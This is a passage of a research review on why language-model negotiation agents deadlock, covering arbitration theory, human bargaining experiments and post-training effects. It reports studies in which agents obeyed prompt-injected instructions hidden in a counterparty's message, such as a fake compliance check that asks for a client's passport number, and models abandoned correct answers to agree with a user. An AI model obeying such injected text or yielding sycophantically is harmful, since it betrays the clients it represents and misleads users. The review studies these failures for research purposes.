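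Some negotiations reported as failures may have ended in agreement. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) audited 30 negotiations by a small Llama model, whose results a program had read from free text. The program recorded three failures, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that two of the three were agreements. One agent had stated the agreed split without using the required word ACCEPT, and another had written ACCEPT on the wrong line. Counting these two as agreements raises the success rate from 90% to about 97%.

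Andric's agents choose from named moves, so his program doesn't have to search their prose for a deal. But if two agents reached a deal in their prose while both played COUNTER, the program would miss it, and only reading the transcripts would reveal it.

#### Five parties without an authority

The closest comparison is *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), which studies a five-party negotiation over a project between a company, a funding ministry, local communities and advocacy groups. They negotiate five issues with four options each. Every party privately scores the options and has a minimum total it should accept. One party secretly wants the talks to fail. Parties take turns proposing a complete deal, everyone else votes on it, and the first deal with four of the five votes passes.

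If the talks fail, each party receives the value of its own minimum, as if it had taken its best alternative elsewhere, and no authority steps in. An agreement counts as invalid if a party accepted less than its own minimum. The study is mainly about whether agents can learn whom to trust over repeated games, but it also reports agreement rates for agents without trust information.

| Model | Agreements without reasoning | Invalid | Agreements with reasoning | Invalid |
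|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | not reported | not reported | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 66.5% | 45.9% | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | not reported | not reported | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 99.5% | 67.8% | 95.5% | 14.7% |

Even the lowest rate, 41.5%, is far above what Andric found without the ledger, and it comes from talks that included a saboteur. Five-party talks between language models can succeed, and so can talks between agents that reason.

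The whole difference can't be attributed to the missing authority, because the studies also differed in other ways. Sarker and colleagues used other models and told most of their agents to treat any deal above their minimum as a success. Their agents also vote yes or no on a complete package, so a party that finds the terms acceptable has an obvious way to say so. Andric's agents can answer each proposal with another one until time runs out. Neither study ran an experiment that removed only the authority, which would show how much of the difference it causes.

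In the table, the two models tested both with and without reasoning reached fewer agreements when they used reasoning, and far fewer that a party should have refused. GPT-5.4-Mini's valid agreements rose from about 32% of games to about 81% with reasoning, although its total agreements fell slightly. Grok-4.1-Fast's total fell much further, but its valid agreements also rose.

An agent that refuses more often may therefore be bargaining better. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiation agents, includes episodes in which no price would be rational for both parties, and it counts any agreement in them as a failure. Sarker and colleagues can tell a good refusal from a bad one because every party has a score for each deal and a minimum score to compare it with. Andric's agents have ranked objectives and red lines, and what they get from a failed negotiation depends on a ruling that the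 regulator never writes, so the number of authority decisions doesn't show whether GPT-5.2's agents were right to hold out.

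## The argument that waiting for the authority is rational

With provider reasoning on, GPT-5.2's agents answered every proposal with another one until time ran out. That looks like a failure to bargain, but an agent that expects a decent ruling and loses nothing by waiting for it has little reason to settle. If so, the authority decisions come from the design of the scenarios, and a sensible human negotiator might have done the same. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

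1. Failing to agree costs the parties nothing, because the authority decides the open issues for free.
2. The authority bases its decision on the positions the parties hold at the end.
3. A party that concedes while the others stand firm therefore gets a worse ruling.
4. So each party does best to hold its position until the deadline.

Andric grants that falling back on the authority carries no penalty, and he expects this to make disagreement somewhat more common than usual. The premise about final positions is less secure. Agents learn from the prompt that the authority will go by "positions taken", but not how it will use them. Conceding would hurt an agent if the authority split the difference between the parties, but would help if it sided with whoever seemed most reasonable.

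### What a concession costs

Suppose A and B must divide 100, and the authority will award the midpoint of their last positions. A demands all 100 and B offers A nothing, so A gets 50. If A alone lowers its demand to 80, it gets 40, the midpoint of 80 and 0. Each point A gives up reduces its award by half a point. The same is true for B, so each does best by staying at its extreme, whatever the other does.

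They could agree on 50 each, but neither would gain by it, since the award is also 50. Proposing an even split is also risky. If A proposes one and B refuses without changing its position, the authority awards A the midpoint of 50 and 0, which is 25. B then gets 75 instead of the 50 it would get by accepting, so it has a reason to refuse.

Now suppose that going to the authority lowers each side's payoff by 5, through fees or delay. If both stay at their extremes, each ends up with 45. Any split that gives A between 45 and 55 is better for both than the award, except that at exactly 45 or 55 one side only breaks even. Economists call this range the contract zone. When going to the authority is free, the zone shrinks to a single point.

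A contract zone doesn't guarantee that either side will make the first offer. If A offers an even split and the authority counts the rejected offer against A, B can refuse, pay the 5 and keep 70. The cost would have to reach 25 before B did as well by accepting. An authority could remove this obstacle without raising the cost if it disregarded rejected offers, because B would then get 45 by refusing and 50 by accepting.

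This argument depends on the authority splitting the difference, and it isn't clear that real arbitrators do. *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004) cites a 1981 paper by the economist Henry Farber that offers another explanation for awards that fall between the parties' offers. The parties may guess what the arbitrator considers fair and place their offers on either side of it. The award then looks like a compromise between their offers, although the offers had no effect on it. If the arbitrator decides this way, a party that concedes and fails to get a deal doesn't receive a worse award for having conceded.

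The example also has only two parties, and neither is the authority. Andric's regulator has even less to fear from waiting than the other four parties, but they could still reach a compromise while it held out.

### Uncertainty and final offers

Even when waiting for the authority loses the parties nothing, they can still have a reason to settle if they can't predict its decision. Suppose the authority ignores their positions and awards A either 20 or 80, with equal odds. The average is still 50, so a party that cares only about the average would accept nothing less, but a risk-averse party would take somewhat less to avoid the gamble.

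Suppose a party's satisfaction rises with the square root of what it receives. The gamble then gives it an expected satisfaction of (√20 + √80)/2, or about 6.71, the same as from a certain 45. B faces the same gamble, so both prefer any split between 45 and 55 to the ruling. The uncertainty creates the same contract zone as a dispute cost of 5. Farber and Harry Katz related arbitrator uncertainty to the size of the contract zone in a 1979 paper on labour disputes, which Dickinson also cites.

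Designers can also deliberately make it riskier to wait for the authority. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any settlement. In final-offer arbitration, which Dickinson traces to a 1966 paper by Stevens, the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal unchanged. An extreme demand is then risky, because the arbitrator may choose the other side's proposal instead.

Suppose the authority has a private view of the fair award to A, equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80, and picks whichever proposal is closer to it. If A demands 100 and B offers 0, A wins half the time and averages 50. If A lowers its demand to 80, it wins whenever the authority's figure is above 40, which is two-thirds of the time. A's average award rises to about 53, whereas the same concession cut its award to 40 under the midpoint rule.

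However, the incentive to moderate ends before the two sides' offers meet. In this example, A does best on average by demanding 80 and B by offering 20. That leaves them 60 points apart with an even chance of 80 or 20, the gamble that the risk-averse parties above would have traded for a certain 45. Dickinson cites theoretical work from the early 1980s that also predicts final offers will stay apart. Whether final-offer arbitration brings more settlements therefore depends on how much people dislike the gamble and how they judge their chances of winning it.

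### The chilling effect in the laboratory

Labour economists have long worried that arbitration discourages the bargaining it is supposed to back up. In what they call the chilling effect, negotiators hold back concessions because they expect the arbitrator to compromise between their final positions. Stevens hoped final-offer rules would reduce this effect. He thought an arbitration procedure may work best when it leads the parties to settle without using it.

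Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, tested this with people bargaining for money. Human arbitrators would have varied between sessions, so the experimenters drew each "fair" award from a fixed distribution, which they used for all the arbitration systems. In another treatment there was no arbitrator, and a pair that failed to agree lost the whole sum.

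Disputes were much rarer when pairs that failed to agree lost the money, as the chilling effect predicts. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration, so it did not remove the effect. Within conventional arbitration, pairs disputed less when the award was more variable, which fits the idea that negotiators settle to avoid uncertainty. The working paper treats this as tentative evidence that negotiators were risk-averse on average. The journal version, *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Farber, Currie and colleagues, 1992), says only that some of them behaved that way.

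Dickinson saw a weakness in the comparison between the two kinds of arbitration. Subjects in the conventional treatment saw 100 past draws from the arbitrator's distribution, whereas subjects in the final-offer treatment saw past pairs of offers and the arbitrator's choice from each pair. Those pairs may have made the arbitrator look more predictable than it was. That would have shrunk the contract zone and produced more disputes for a reason unrelated to the final-offer rule.

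In his own experiment, he gave everyone the same table of 100 draws. Forty-eight pairs of students bargained over a number that determined how they would divide $2. They exchanged only numerical offers, in 20 two-minute rounds. Each pair played five rounds without arbitration, in which they earned nothing if they failed to agree, and five under each of three arbitration systems.

All three arbitration systems led to more disputes than having no arbitration. Conventional arbitration led to the fewest of the three, although its advantage over final-offer arbitration was statistically significant in only one of Dickinson's two regression models. Combined arbitration led to the most. It applies final-offer rules if the figure the arbitrator considers fair lies between the two offers, and conventional rules otherwise. In theory this makes the final offers converge until no dispute is left, but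 the students' offers stayed about as far apart as under final-offer rules.

The students' earnings show roughly how often they failed to agree without an arbitrator. Each pair shared $2 per round unless a dispute destroyed the money, so students would have averaged $20 over the session if no money had been destroyed. They actually averaged $18.92. If that figure includes no attendance fee, the missing $1.08 means that about 22% of the rounds without arbitration ended in dispute. By comparison, laboratory pairs typically fail to agree about half the time under either standard form of arbitration.

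#### Optimistic negotiators

If people dislike risk, the riskier systems should have produced more settlements than conventional arbitration. They did not, and Dickinson attributes this to each side expecting the arbitrator to favour it. In separate experiments he asked subjects what they thought the computer arbitrator would consider fair. The true average was 500. Those who gained from low numbers expected 466 on average, and those who gained from high numbers expected 524.

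At half a cent per unit, those expectations are worth $1.17 to one side and $1.12 to the other, a total of $2.29 from a pot of $2. No division can give both what they expect. They will settle only if avoiding the gamble is worth at least 29 cents to the two of them combined. A risky procedure may therefore fail to encourage settlement, because the uncertainty also makes it easier for each party to imagine a favourable ruling.

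In a later review, *Alternative dispute resolution*, Dickinson (2014) concludes that optimism affects whether people settle more than attitudes to risk do. In experiments he describes, a non-binding recommendation from a third party lowered the dispute rate even when the arbitrator later ignored it completely. If only risk mattered, the recommendation should have increased disputes by making the outcome more predictable, but it also gave the parties a common figure to settle around and probably corrected some of their optimism.

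These experiments support the central idea of the waiting argument, since people settle less often when a third party will protect them from the consequences of not agreeing. Dickinson also mentions Canadian public-sector data in which disputes were more common under compulsory arbitration than where workers had a right to strike. But the effect in people is far too small to explain why only one of 315 runs ended in agreement, since students with a free fallback still settled many of their negotiations.

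The students also had an easier task. They bargained in pairs over one number and could finish at any time by accepting the offer on the screen. This could explain some of the gap even if Andric's agents were as willing to settle as the students.

### Scripted agents under the same deadline

Andric uses three results to answer the argument that waiting is rational. Simple programs often reach agreement under the same deadline. DeepSeek's agents soften their positions, which an agent waiting for a ruling should have no reason to do. Agents that keep a ledger usually settle.

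The programs, or scripted agents, follow fixed rules and contain no language model. Six groups of them each played the original trading-limits case 15 times, with the same labelling rule. All five parties in a group followed the same policy, except in the mixed group.

| Policy | What each agent does | Agreements in 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based conceder | Becomes more likely to concede as time runs out; switches to SUPPORT once it has softened twice and seen two others soften | 14 |
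| Noisy conceder | Follows the time-based policy, with 10% random noise in its moves | 13 |
| Mixed group | Follows one of the other policies, but never the hardliner's | 13 |
| Satisficer | Supports a settlement once it has seen enough softening to reach a threshold, set between 3 and 5 | 7 |
| Reciprocator | Concedes with probability 0.6, but only after another party softens; has a weak tendency to concede late anyway | 0 |
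| Hardliner | Plays COUNTER every turn | 0 |

The time-based conceder's chance of conceding on turn *t* is (*t*/15) raised to a power, which Andric drew separately for each agent from between 0.5 and 3. With a power of 1, the chance is a third on turn 5 and two-thirds on turn 10. With a power of 3, it is about 4% on turn 5 and 30% on turn 10. The chance is 100% on turn 15 whatever the power.

Andric concludes that agents that take ordinary initiative reach agreement in this environment, and that holding out is therefore not the only sensible way to play. The result does show that agreement is practically possible under the protocol.

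But the time-based scripts were almost bound to agree. A compromise needs three concessions from two agents in the last ten turns. If all five agents drew the slowest schedule, a power of 3, and kept using it, they would still average about 4.2 concessions over those turns. Some would switch to SUPPORT first, which counts towards consensus instead. None of the policies in the table depends on the terms on offer, so a time-based agent is as likely to concede on turn 12 to a bad proposal as to a good one.

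So the scripts show that agreement was reachable, but they don't show that waiting was a mistake. To show that waiting was a mistake, Andric would need to compare what the conceders got with what the authority would have given them, and the scenarios don't assign a value to either. He also left hardliners out of the mixed group. A hardliner surrounded by conceders might have done better than any of them, just as B's award in the example with 100 to divide rises from 50 to 60 when A concedes to 80 and B stands firm.

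#### Softening, the ledger and a clearer fallback

Andric's second reply is that agents who were rationally holding out would produce flat transcripts. GPT-5.2's transcripts are flat, but DeepSeek's aren't. Yet in all 15 of DeepSeek's electricity runs with provider reasoning, Andric found that some party was still rejecting another's core demand in the final turns, most often the utilities' demand to recover their costs. An agent that expected the authority to look at final positions could safely be flexible early on, provided it returned to a firm position before the deadline. DeepSeek's agents may not have planned this, but their softening doesn't rule it out.

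The third reply is that agents with a ledger agree under the same deadline. This is stronger evidence that the deadline doesn't force a deadlock, but it doesn't show that the agents were right to agree. If the authority would have given them better terms, the ledger left them worse off.

Andric's variant that made it clearer who would decide if the talks failed seems directly relevant to the fallback. Gemini's agents had never settled with provider reasoning on, so the change couldn't reduce agreement there. With the ledger, they could have become less willing to settle, but they still agreed in all 15 runs, with 12 compromises and 3 consensuses.

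This suggests that agents with a ledger don't hold out just because they know who will decide. But the variant didn't change what the agents lose by failing to agree or the weight the authority would give each party's position, and the argument for waiting depends on both. The agents also weren't told what the authority was likely to award, the kind of information that helped people in the experiments with non-binding recommendations.

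### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would give each agent a private table of points for every possible outcome on the five issues, and the prompt would state exactly how the authority will rule. The experimenter could then change what waiting is worth while keeping the models, the moves and the number of turns the same.

The example with 100 to divide shows how much the incentives would change. The table assumes that both parties hold their extreme positions and that the authority, if there is one, awards the midpoint.

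| Fallback | What each party gets by waiting | Splits that both prefer to waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Authority decides for free | 50 | None; an even split is exactly as good |
| Authority decides, at a cost of 5 each | 45 | A gets more than 45 and less than 55 |
| Authority decides, at a cost of 25 each | 25 | A gets more than 25 and less than 75 |
| No authority, and no deal pays nothing | 0 | Any split that gives both something |

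If agents hold out because waiting pays, they should settle more often further down the table. They should also settle more often if the authority promises to ignore rejected offers, because the first to move no longer risks a worse ruling. If the same agents keep playing COUNTER when failure leaves everyone with nothing, the argument can't explain their behavior, because waiting is then a mistake.

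In some runs, an outside program should make the regulator's ruling, so that no negotiator can decide the case itself. It would also help to place a single language-model agent among agents that concede as time passes, and compare the points it earns when it holds out with the points it earns when it concedes. Without that comparison, a higher agreement rate could just mean that the agents had become easier to exploit.

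### Whether models respond to incentives

For the waiting argument to explain why negotiations end with an authority deciding, language models must respond to what they would lose by failing to agree. Bargaining studies with known payoffs suggest that they do, but not very precisely.

The evidence from small models is mixed. In one task in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two small Llama models divided two goods that they valued differently. They could get the most value if each took the good it preferred. Without a formal protocol, their successful negotiations captured about 75% to 76% of that value on average, roughly the same as the 75% they would have got by splitting both goods evenly.

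The study also included a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best policy under this rule, because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price. One Llama model bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials. The other did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Whether an agent responds to an incentive can therefore depend on which model it runs on.

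The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* is a much larger test, with 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. Both know the formulas that determine their profits, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. If they fail to agree, both get nothing, which is nearly the opposite of Andric's fallback.

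Delay also makes a deal worth less to each side. Each side has a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that it keeps after each round of waiting, and both sides know both factors. A party with a factor of 0.9 loses a tenth of the value each round. For a party with a factor of 0.4, a deal in round three is worth 16% of the same deal in round one.

A party that loses more by waiting should accept a smaller share, and the agents did adjust in that direction. In the study's main set of negotiations, buyers got 70.9% of the joint profit when the seller was impatient and 40.2% when the buyer was. The theoretical benchmark for rational play predicted about 91% and 13%. The buyers' share thus changed by about 31 percentage points, while the theory predicted a change of 78. All nine models divided the profit more equally than the theory predicted.

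The agents also settled faster when delay reduced their payoffs more. Negotiations averaged 3.39 rounds when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4 and 2.82 when the seller's was 0.4. When the researchers removed discounting from the prompt, the talks took longer. The agents evidently took the loss from waiting into account, though not enough to settle as early as in the benchmark.

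The agents handled subtler incentives less well. A buyer facing high demand can gain by pretending that demand is low, and the researchers looked for such pretence in the agents' reasoning. In theory, impatient buyers should have shown it most often, but they showed it least. This matters for the waiting argument because some of its premises are harder to work out than others. An agent can easily see that a failed negotiation carries no penalty, but it needs more foresight to realise that an offer made now could weaken its case before an authority several turns later.

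The supply-chain study also tested GPT-5.2, which is the most useful comparison with Andric's results. When GPT-5.2 played both sides, it reached agreement every time, after 2.68 rounds on average. Raising its reasoning effort shortened the negotiations without changing how often they succeeded. GPT-5.2 could also hold out when that was profitable. As a seller facing the smaller GPT-5-mini, it took 2.46 rounds to settle and earned $931 on average. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, the talks took 2.03 rounds and it earned $680.

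So whether GPT-5.2 keeps making counter-offers depends on the setting. It settled when it would have lost the whole deal by failing to agree, and never settled in Andric's reasoning runs, where it lost nothing by failing. A model that responds to incentives would behave like this, so the waiting argument is a serious possible explanation for GPT-5.2's deadlocks. But its supply-chain agents also had one opponent, a profit formula and a way to accept the offer in front of them, and any of these could be why they settled.

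## What training may contribute: deference to rank or a narrowed choice of moves

A model may also fail to settle because of a habit it learned in training, regardless of what it gains by waiting. Post-training could plausibly leave either of two relevant habits, which would produce opposite patterns in the transcripts.

One possibility is that training makes models defer to whoever appears to be in charge. Developers post-train a model partly on people's judgements of its answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If training has this effect, the four parties facing the regulator would back its proposals or concede to them, while the regulator, which has nobody above it, would hold firm. Most runs would then end in agreement on the regulator's terms.

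The other possibility is that training narrows the choice of moves. Post-training favours good answers over the full range that people would give, so a model might repeat the move that is easiest to defend, whoever it is negotiating with. If so, all five agents, including the regulator, should keep making counter-offers until time runs out.

### Who counters whom

With provider reasoning on, GPT-5.2's transcripts are what we would expect if training had narrowed its choice of moves. All 675 moves were COUNTER. If the agents speak in a fixed rotation, the four parties below the regulator made 540 of these moves, never backing the regulator or giving way to it, and the regulator made the other 135. Andric notes that all 15 runs in one set followed the same sequence of moves, even though outside attention varied across 12 levels.

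The regulator may have left the others little to defer to, since its opening complaint was that nobody had proposed a draft. But that complaint also gave the Public Interest Alliance an easy chance to side with the regulator, which feared unlimited exemptions. The Alliance wanted much the same thing on this issue and was still objecting to open-ended exemptions on the last turn, yet it played COUNTER every time. A model inclined to defer would probably have taken that chance.

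DeepSeek's agents did play SUPPORT, 41 times in the electricity scenario with provider reasoning. In the published excerpt, one agent backs another party's proposal, not the regulator's. Andric doesn't report whose proposals the other SUPPORT moves backed, but the logs he released should make it possible to count them, which would be a simple test of deference. If rank made no difference, about a quarter of the parties' support would go to the regulator, because it is one of the four others that each party can back. A much larger share would suggest that the parties deferred to the regulator or that it wrote better proposals.

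In the one published excerpt of a successful negotiation, where Gemini's agents kept a ledger, Continental accepted a "safe harbor" framework because it gave legal certainty for its market-making revenue. It's hard to read this concession as submission to the regulator, because Continental's reason was about the terms and the framework resembles the clear-cut exemptions that the trade association wanted. The regulator conceded last, after noting that the key stakeholders agreed.

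### Whether models yield to rank

The parties' refusal to defer would be unsurprising if language models ignored rank altogether. Some experiments suggest that they don't.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* adapts a classic sociology experiment. Two model instances read the same film review and each rate how positive it is, from 0 to 1. They are then told each other's standing, shown both ratings and allowed to revise their own. An instance counts as deferring if it moves its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's. Some pairs are two instances of GPT-4.1-nano, and others match GPT-4.1-nano with the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

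| Pair | Standing | First instance defers | Second instance defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano twice | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano twice | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
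| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | Not stated | 75.8% | 75.4% |

When both instances are the same model, the junior instance defers 35 percentage points more often than the senior one. More than half of this gap comes from the senior instance, which defers about 18 points less than at equal standing. The junior instance defers 15 points more than at equal standing. Rank barely affects GPT-3.5-turbo, which defers between 74% and 78% of the time whatever its label.

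The thesis attributes the high rates of deference in mixed pairs to differences in capability, but the stronger model deferred about as often as the weaker one unless it was senior. A simpler explanation may be that two copies of one model often start with the same rating. An instance that already matches its partner can't move towards it, so measured deference would be lower in those pairs.

The labels also mix rank with knowledge. The senior instance is a "senior expert and team leader" and the junior one is a trainee, so a trainee that adjusts its rating may be deferring to expertise rather than rank. Andric's regulator has formal power, but that gives Continental no reason to think the regulator knows more about Continental's business. The instances rating films have nothing to lose by changing their ratings.

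*Belief in Authority* (2026) examines groups of agents that discuss and evaluate answers together, with some agents given authoritative roles. Those agents kept their positions, while agents representing the general public gradually changed theirs. These tendencies formed early and then stabilised. The same pattern appeared when the researchers controlled what was said in the discussion, so they attribute it to the role labels.

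So rank may make its holder firmer as well as making others more flexible. The regulator's constant counter-offers fit that pattern, but the counter-offers from the other four parties, which make up most of what needs explaining, do not.

#### An invented rule and an injected instruction

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in negotiations where the other side has authority. In the test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, each agent bargains for a client over something like a refund or a rental deposit, for at most ten turns, against a counterparty that follows a script. Liu built 252 situations, each with seven versions that differ only in the counterparty's tactics, and used 205 of the situations for the final test.

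In the false-authority version, the counterparty invents a legal or policy limit on what it can offer. It makes concessions on the same schedule as in the cooperative version, so any difference between the two versions comes from what it says. In another version, it hides an instruction to the agent in its message, for example by presenting a demand for a passport number as an automated compliance check.

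Liu scores an episode as a "faithful success" if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaching its duties to the client. The right outcome is an agreement within the client's limits if one is possible, and no deal otherwise. Breaches include accepting terms below the client's limit, accepting an offer without an approval the client requires, and revealing confidential facts.

| Counterparty's tactic | Change in faithful success, in points | Change in breach rate, in points |
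|---|---|---|
| Invented legal or policy limit | +1 | 0 |
| Injected instruction | −12 | +16 |
| Request for unnecessary private information | −3 | +4 |
| False urgency | 0 | +1 |
| Low opening offer and slow concessions | −7 | +6 |
| Refusal to move, with a claimed final offer | −9 | +3 |

The invented limit barely changed the rate of faithful success from its baseline of 38%. This is weaker evidence against deference than it looks, because the measure would miss one obvious form of it. An agent that believed the invented limit might accept a poor offer that was still above its client's minimum, and Liu would count that as a success as long as the agent had obtained any approval it needed and committed no other breach. By contrast, many of the injected instructions were requests for private facts, and an agent that handed them over committed a breach. The scoring was therefore more likely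 to detect obedience to an injected instruction than to a false rule.

Even with that caveat, the difference makes sense because post-training teaches models to follow instructions in a prompt. An injected instruction directs the agent to do something, while a false limit only describes a constraint on the other side. Depending on the model, agents followed between 5% and 57% of the injected instructions that reached them. In Andric's scenarios, the regulator proposes terms and objects to other parties' terms, but it doesn't instruct anyone to play SUPPORT, so a habit of following instructions would have little effect.

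#### Committees with a chair

A committee chair comes closer to the kind of authority in Andric's protocol. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, with twelve GPT-4o agents as its members. The agents discuss the economy, state the rates they favour and vote on a rate the chair proposes. If at least half dissent, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

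The researchers then had the President demand a cut of one percentage point. In one arm, only the chair knew of the demand, and the program pulled the chair's proposal part or all of the way towards it. They ran five trials at each strength of pressure. Even when the chair proposed the 2.625% the President wanted, the committee ended up at 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without pressure. Whenever the chair's proposal moved noticeably, between eight and all eleven of the other members dissented.

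These members plainly didn't follow their chair, but the researchers had set how strongly a member must disagree before it dissents. They calibrated this threshold so that ordinary meetings produce about as much dissent as real ones, roughly 4% to 8%. A proposal more than a percentage point from the committee's view would exceed almost any sensible threshold. Because of the calibration, the 98% pass rate for the chair's proposals in the simulated historical meetings isn't evidence of deference either.

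In the other arm, every member knew what the President wanted. The committee then settled 9.7 basis points (about a tenth of a percentage point) lower than under private pressure. When the President publicly demanded a rise of the same size, it settled 11.5 basis points higher. Kazinnik and Sinclair take this symmetry as a sign that members used the demand as a common reference point rather than accommodating the President's preference. But agents that defer to the President would also move in whichever direction he or she asked. Distinguishing the two explanations would require attributing the same number to a person without rank.

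An accurate simulation can't show whether agents defer to rank, either. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) simulated an interest-rate committee in which a chair and other officials voted on three options. The simulation matched the real decision in six of the eight meetings held in 2018. It could have matched them whether the members followed the chair or judged the economy for themselves.

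### Agreement with a user or a majority

Other experiments measure *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. This kind of yielding doesn't require anyone to hold a higher rank. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models judge whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine. Half were fabricated. After the model's first answer, the user sometimes asked whether it was sure and sometimes claimed that the opposite was true.

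Models reversed between 4% and 11% of their answers when the user asked them to reconsider. When the user contradicted them, they reversed between 15% and 34%. On average, they abandoned a correct answer in 19.4% of these trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. Models with reasoning abandoned a correct answer less often than models without it (17.3% against 21.5%), but the difference could be due to chance.

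The published figures are not fully consistent. If models lose 19.4 points of accuracy and regain 6.1, their accuracy should fall by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. The headline increase in the share of reviews that models called genuine is 12.8 points, while the results for the six models average 11.2. The models clearly gave way to the user, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

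Sycophancy of this kind wouldn't explain a deadlock. No user speaks in Andric's negotiations, but agents might treat each other as they would a user. If they did, they would give way when another party objected, and the authority would rarely have to decide anything.

Conformity experiments test whether a model defers to a group rather than to a user. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) has a model answer a multiple-choice question after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The design comes from Solomon Asch's experiments with people, who went along with the majority on about 32% of the trials in which it was wrong. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduces BenchForm, a benchmark that tests whether agents working together conform in this way. Both papers use questions with a correct answer, and the pressure comes from how many participants agree rather than from anyone's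 rank.

Conformity could prolong a deadlock in this protocol, although it normally helps a group agree. Each agent sees the last five public turns. If all five are counter-offers, an agent that copies the group will make another one, and the next agent will also see five counter-offers. Copying could explain some of the later repetition, but not the first counter-offer, which GPT-5.2's regulator made before anyone else had spoken.

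To test whether agents copy each other or have narrowed to a single defensible move, an experimenter could script two of the parties to support a draft in the first round. If the other agents copy, they should become more supportive whatever the draft contains, whereas if they have narrowed to one move, they should keep making counter-offers.

### How post-training could narrow behaviour

If people in a given situation concede a quarter of the time, a model that had learned perfectly from human text would concede just as often. Post-training rewards the better answer, so an answer only slightly better than the alternatives can become the one the model almost always gives.

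Andric borrows a way of describing this from behavioural game theory. In a *quantal response* model, people choose better options more often but still make mistakes, especially when mistakes cost little. The probability of choosing an action *a* with payoff *u(a)* is

P(*a*) = exp(λ*u(a)*) / Σ exp(λ*u(b)*),

where the sum covers every available action *b*. The number λ measures precision. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as λ grows, the best action crowds out the rest. Andric places his ideal "solver" at infinite precision, and describes GPT-5.2 with provider reasoning as almost a textbook case.

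Suppose an agent chooses only between COUNTER and CONCEDE, and COUNTER looks better by one unit of payoff. The probability of conceding is then 1/(1 + e^λ). If the agents speak in rotation, a compromise means at least three concessions in the last ten moves. The table assumes that every move is independent of the others.

| Precision, λ | Chance that a move is a concession | Chance of at least three concessions in ten moves |
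|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 53% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |

A modest loss of range in single moves can therefore eliminate almost all compromises. Going from 12% to 5% here cuts the chance of compromise to about a tenth, though it might look like a small change in a benchmark that tests one answer at a time.

The same calculation helps explain DeepSeek's results. In the electricity scenario with provider reasoning, 3.8% of its genuine moves were concessions. If moves were independent, that rate would produce three concessions in the last ten turns in only about one run in 200. DeepSeek's more frequent SUPPORT moves don't count towards a compromise, so its agents can look flexible while still being very far from a settlement.

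Real concessions are not independent. One party may concede because another just did, which would make settlements more common than the table implies.

Raising a model's temperature isn't equivalent to lowering λ, because temperature spreads out the choice of the next piece of text, while quantal response depends on the payoff of the whole action. At a temperature of 1.0, a model normally draws from its learned probabilities without sharpening them. Without the ledger, Gemini's agents reached no agreement even at that setting, so cautious sampling alone doesn't explain their rigidity.

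#### Evidence from single answers

The direct evidence that post-training narrows behaviour comes from studies outside negotiation, which Andric reviews. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models, which have had no post-training, were better than post-trained models at producing random choices and at games that call for a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a good player has to choose each option about a third of the time, because an opponent can learn to beat a player who always picks the same one.

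A model's answers can become more varied without becoming more like people's. SimBench (Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares the distribution of a model's answers with that of human answers to the same questions. According to Andric's summary, alignment training made models more capable but worsened the match, and letting them compute for longer before answering didn't close the gap. Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Makes Large Language Models Less Human-Like*, also found that post-trained models were worse as models of human cognition.

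Karouzos and colleagues (2026) compared versions of models saved at successive stages of training and traced the loss of variety to particular stages. They also concluded that the loss lies in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and not in the format of its answers.

*Reasoning Aligns Language Models to Human Cognition* (Guiomar and colleagues, 2026) reports what Andric describes as the opposite finding, in one setting with a single agent. This may not contradict the other findings outright, since a model could become less like people through post-training generally and regain some of that likeness by reasoning on a particular task. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that every kind of post-training moves a model away from human behaviour.

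All these studies examine a model's answers to fixed questions. In a negotiation, each answer becomes part of the next agent's prompt, so a small bias can compound. The outcome also depends on when agents concede. Three concessions from at least two agents make a compromise only if all three fall within the last ten turns. At turn 12, concessions on turns 7, 9 and 12 would qualify, but concessions on turns 2, 7 and 12 would not. A benchmark that scores each answer separately would score both sequences the same.

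#### What narrowing leaves unexplained

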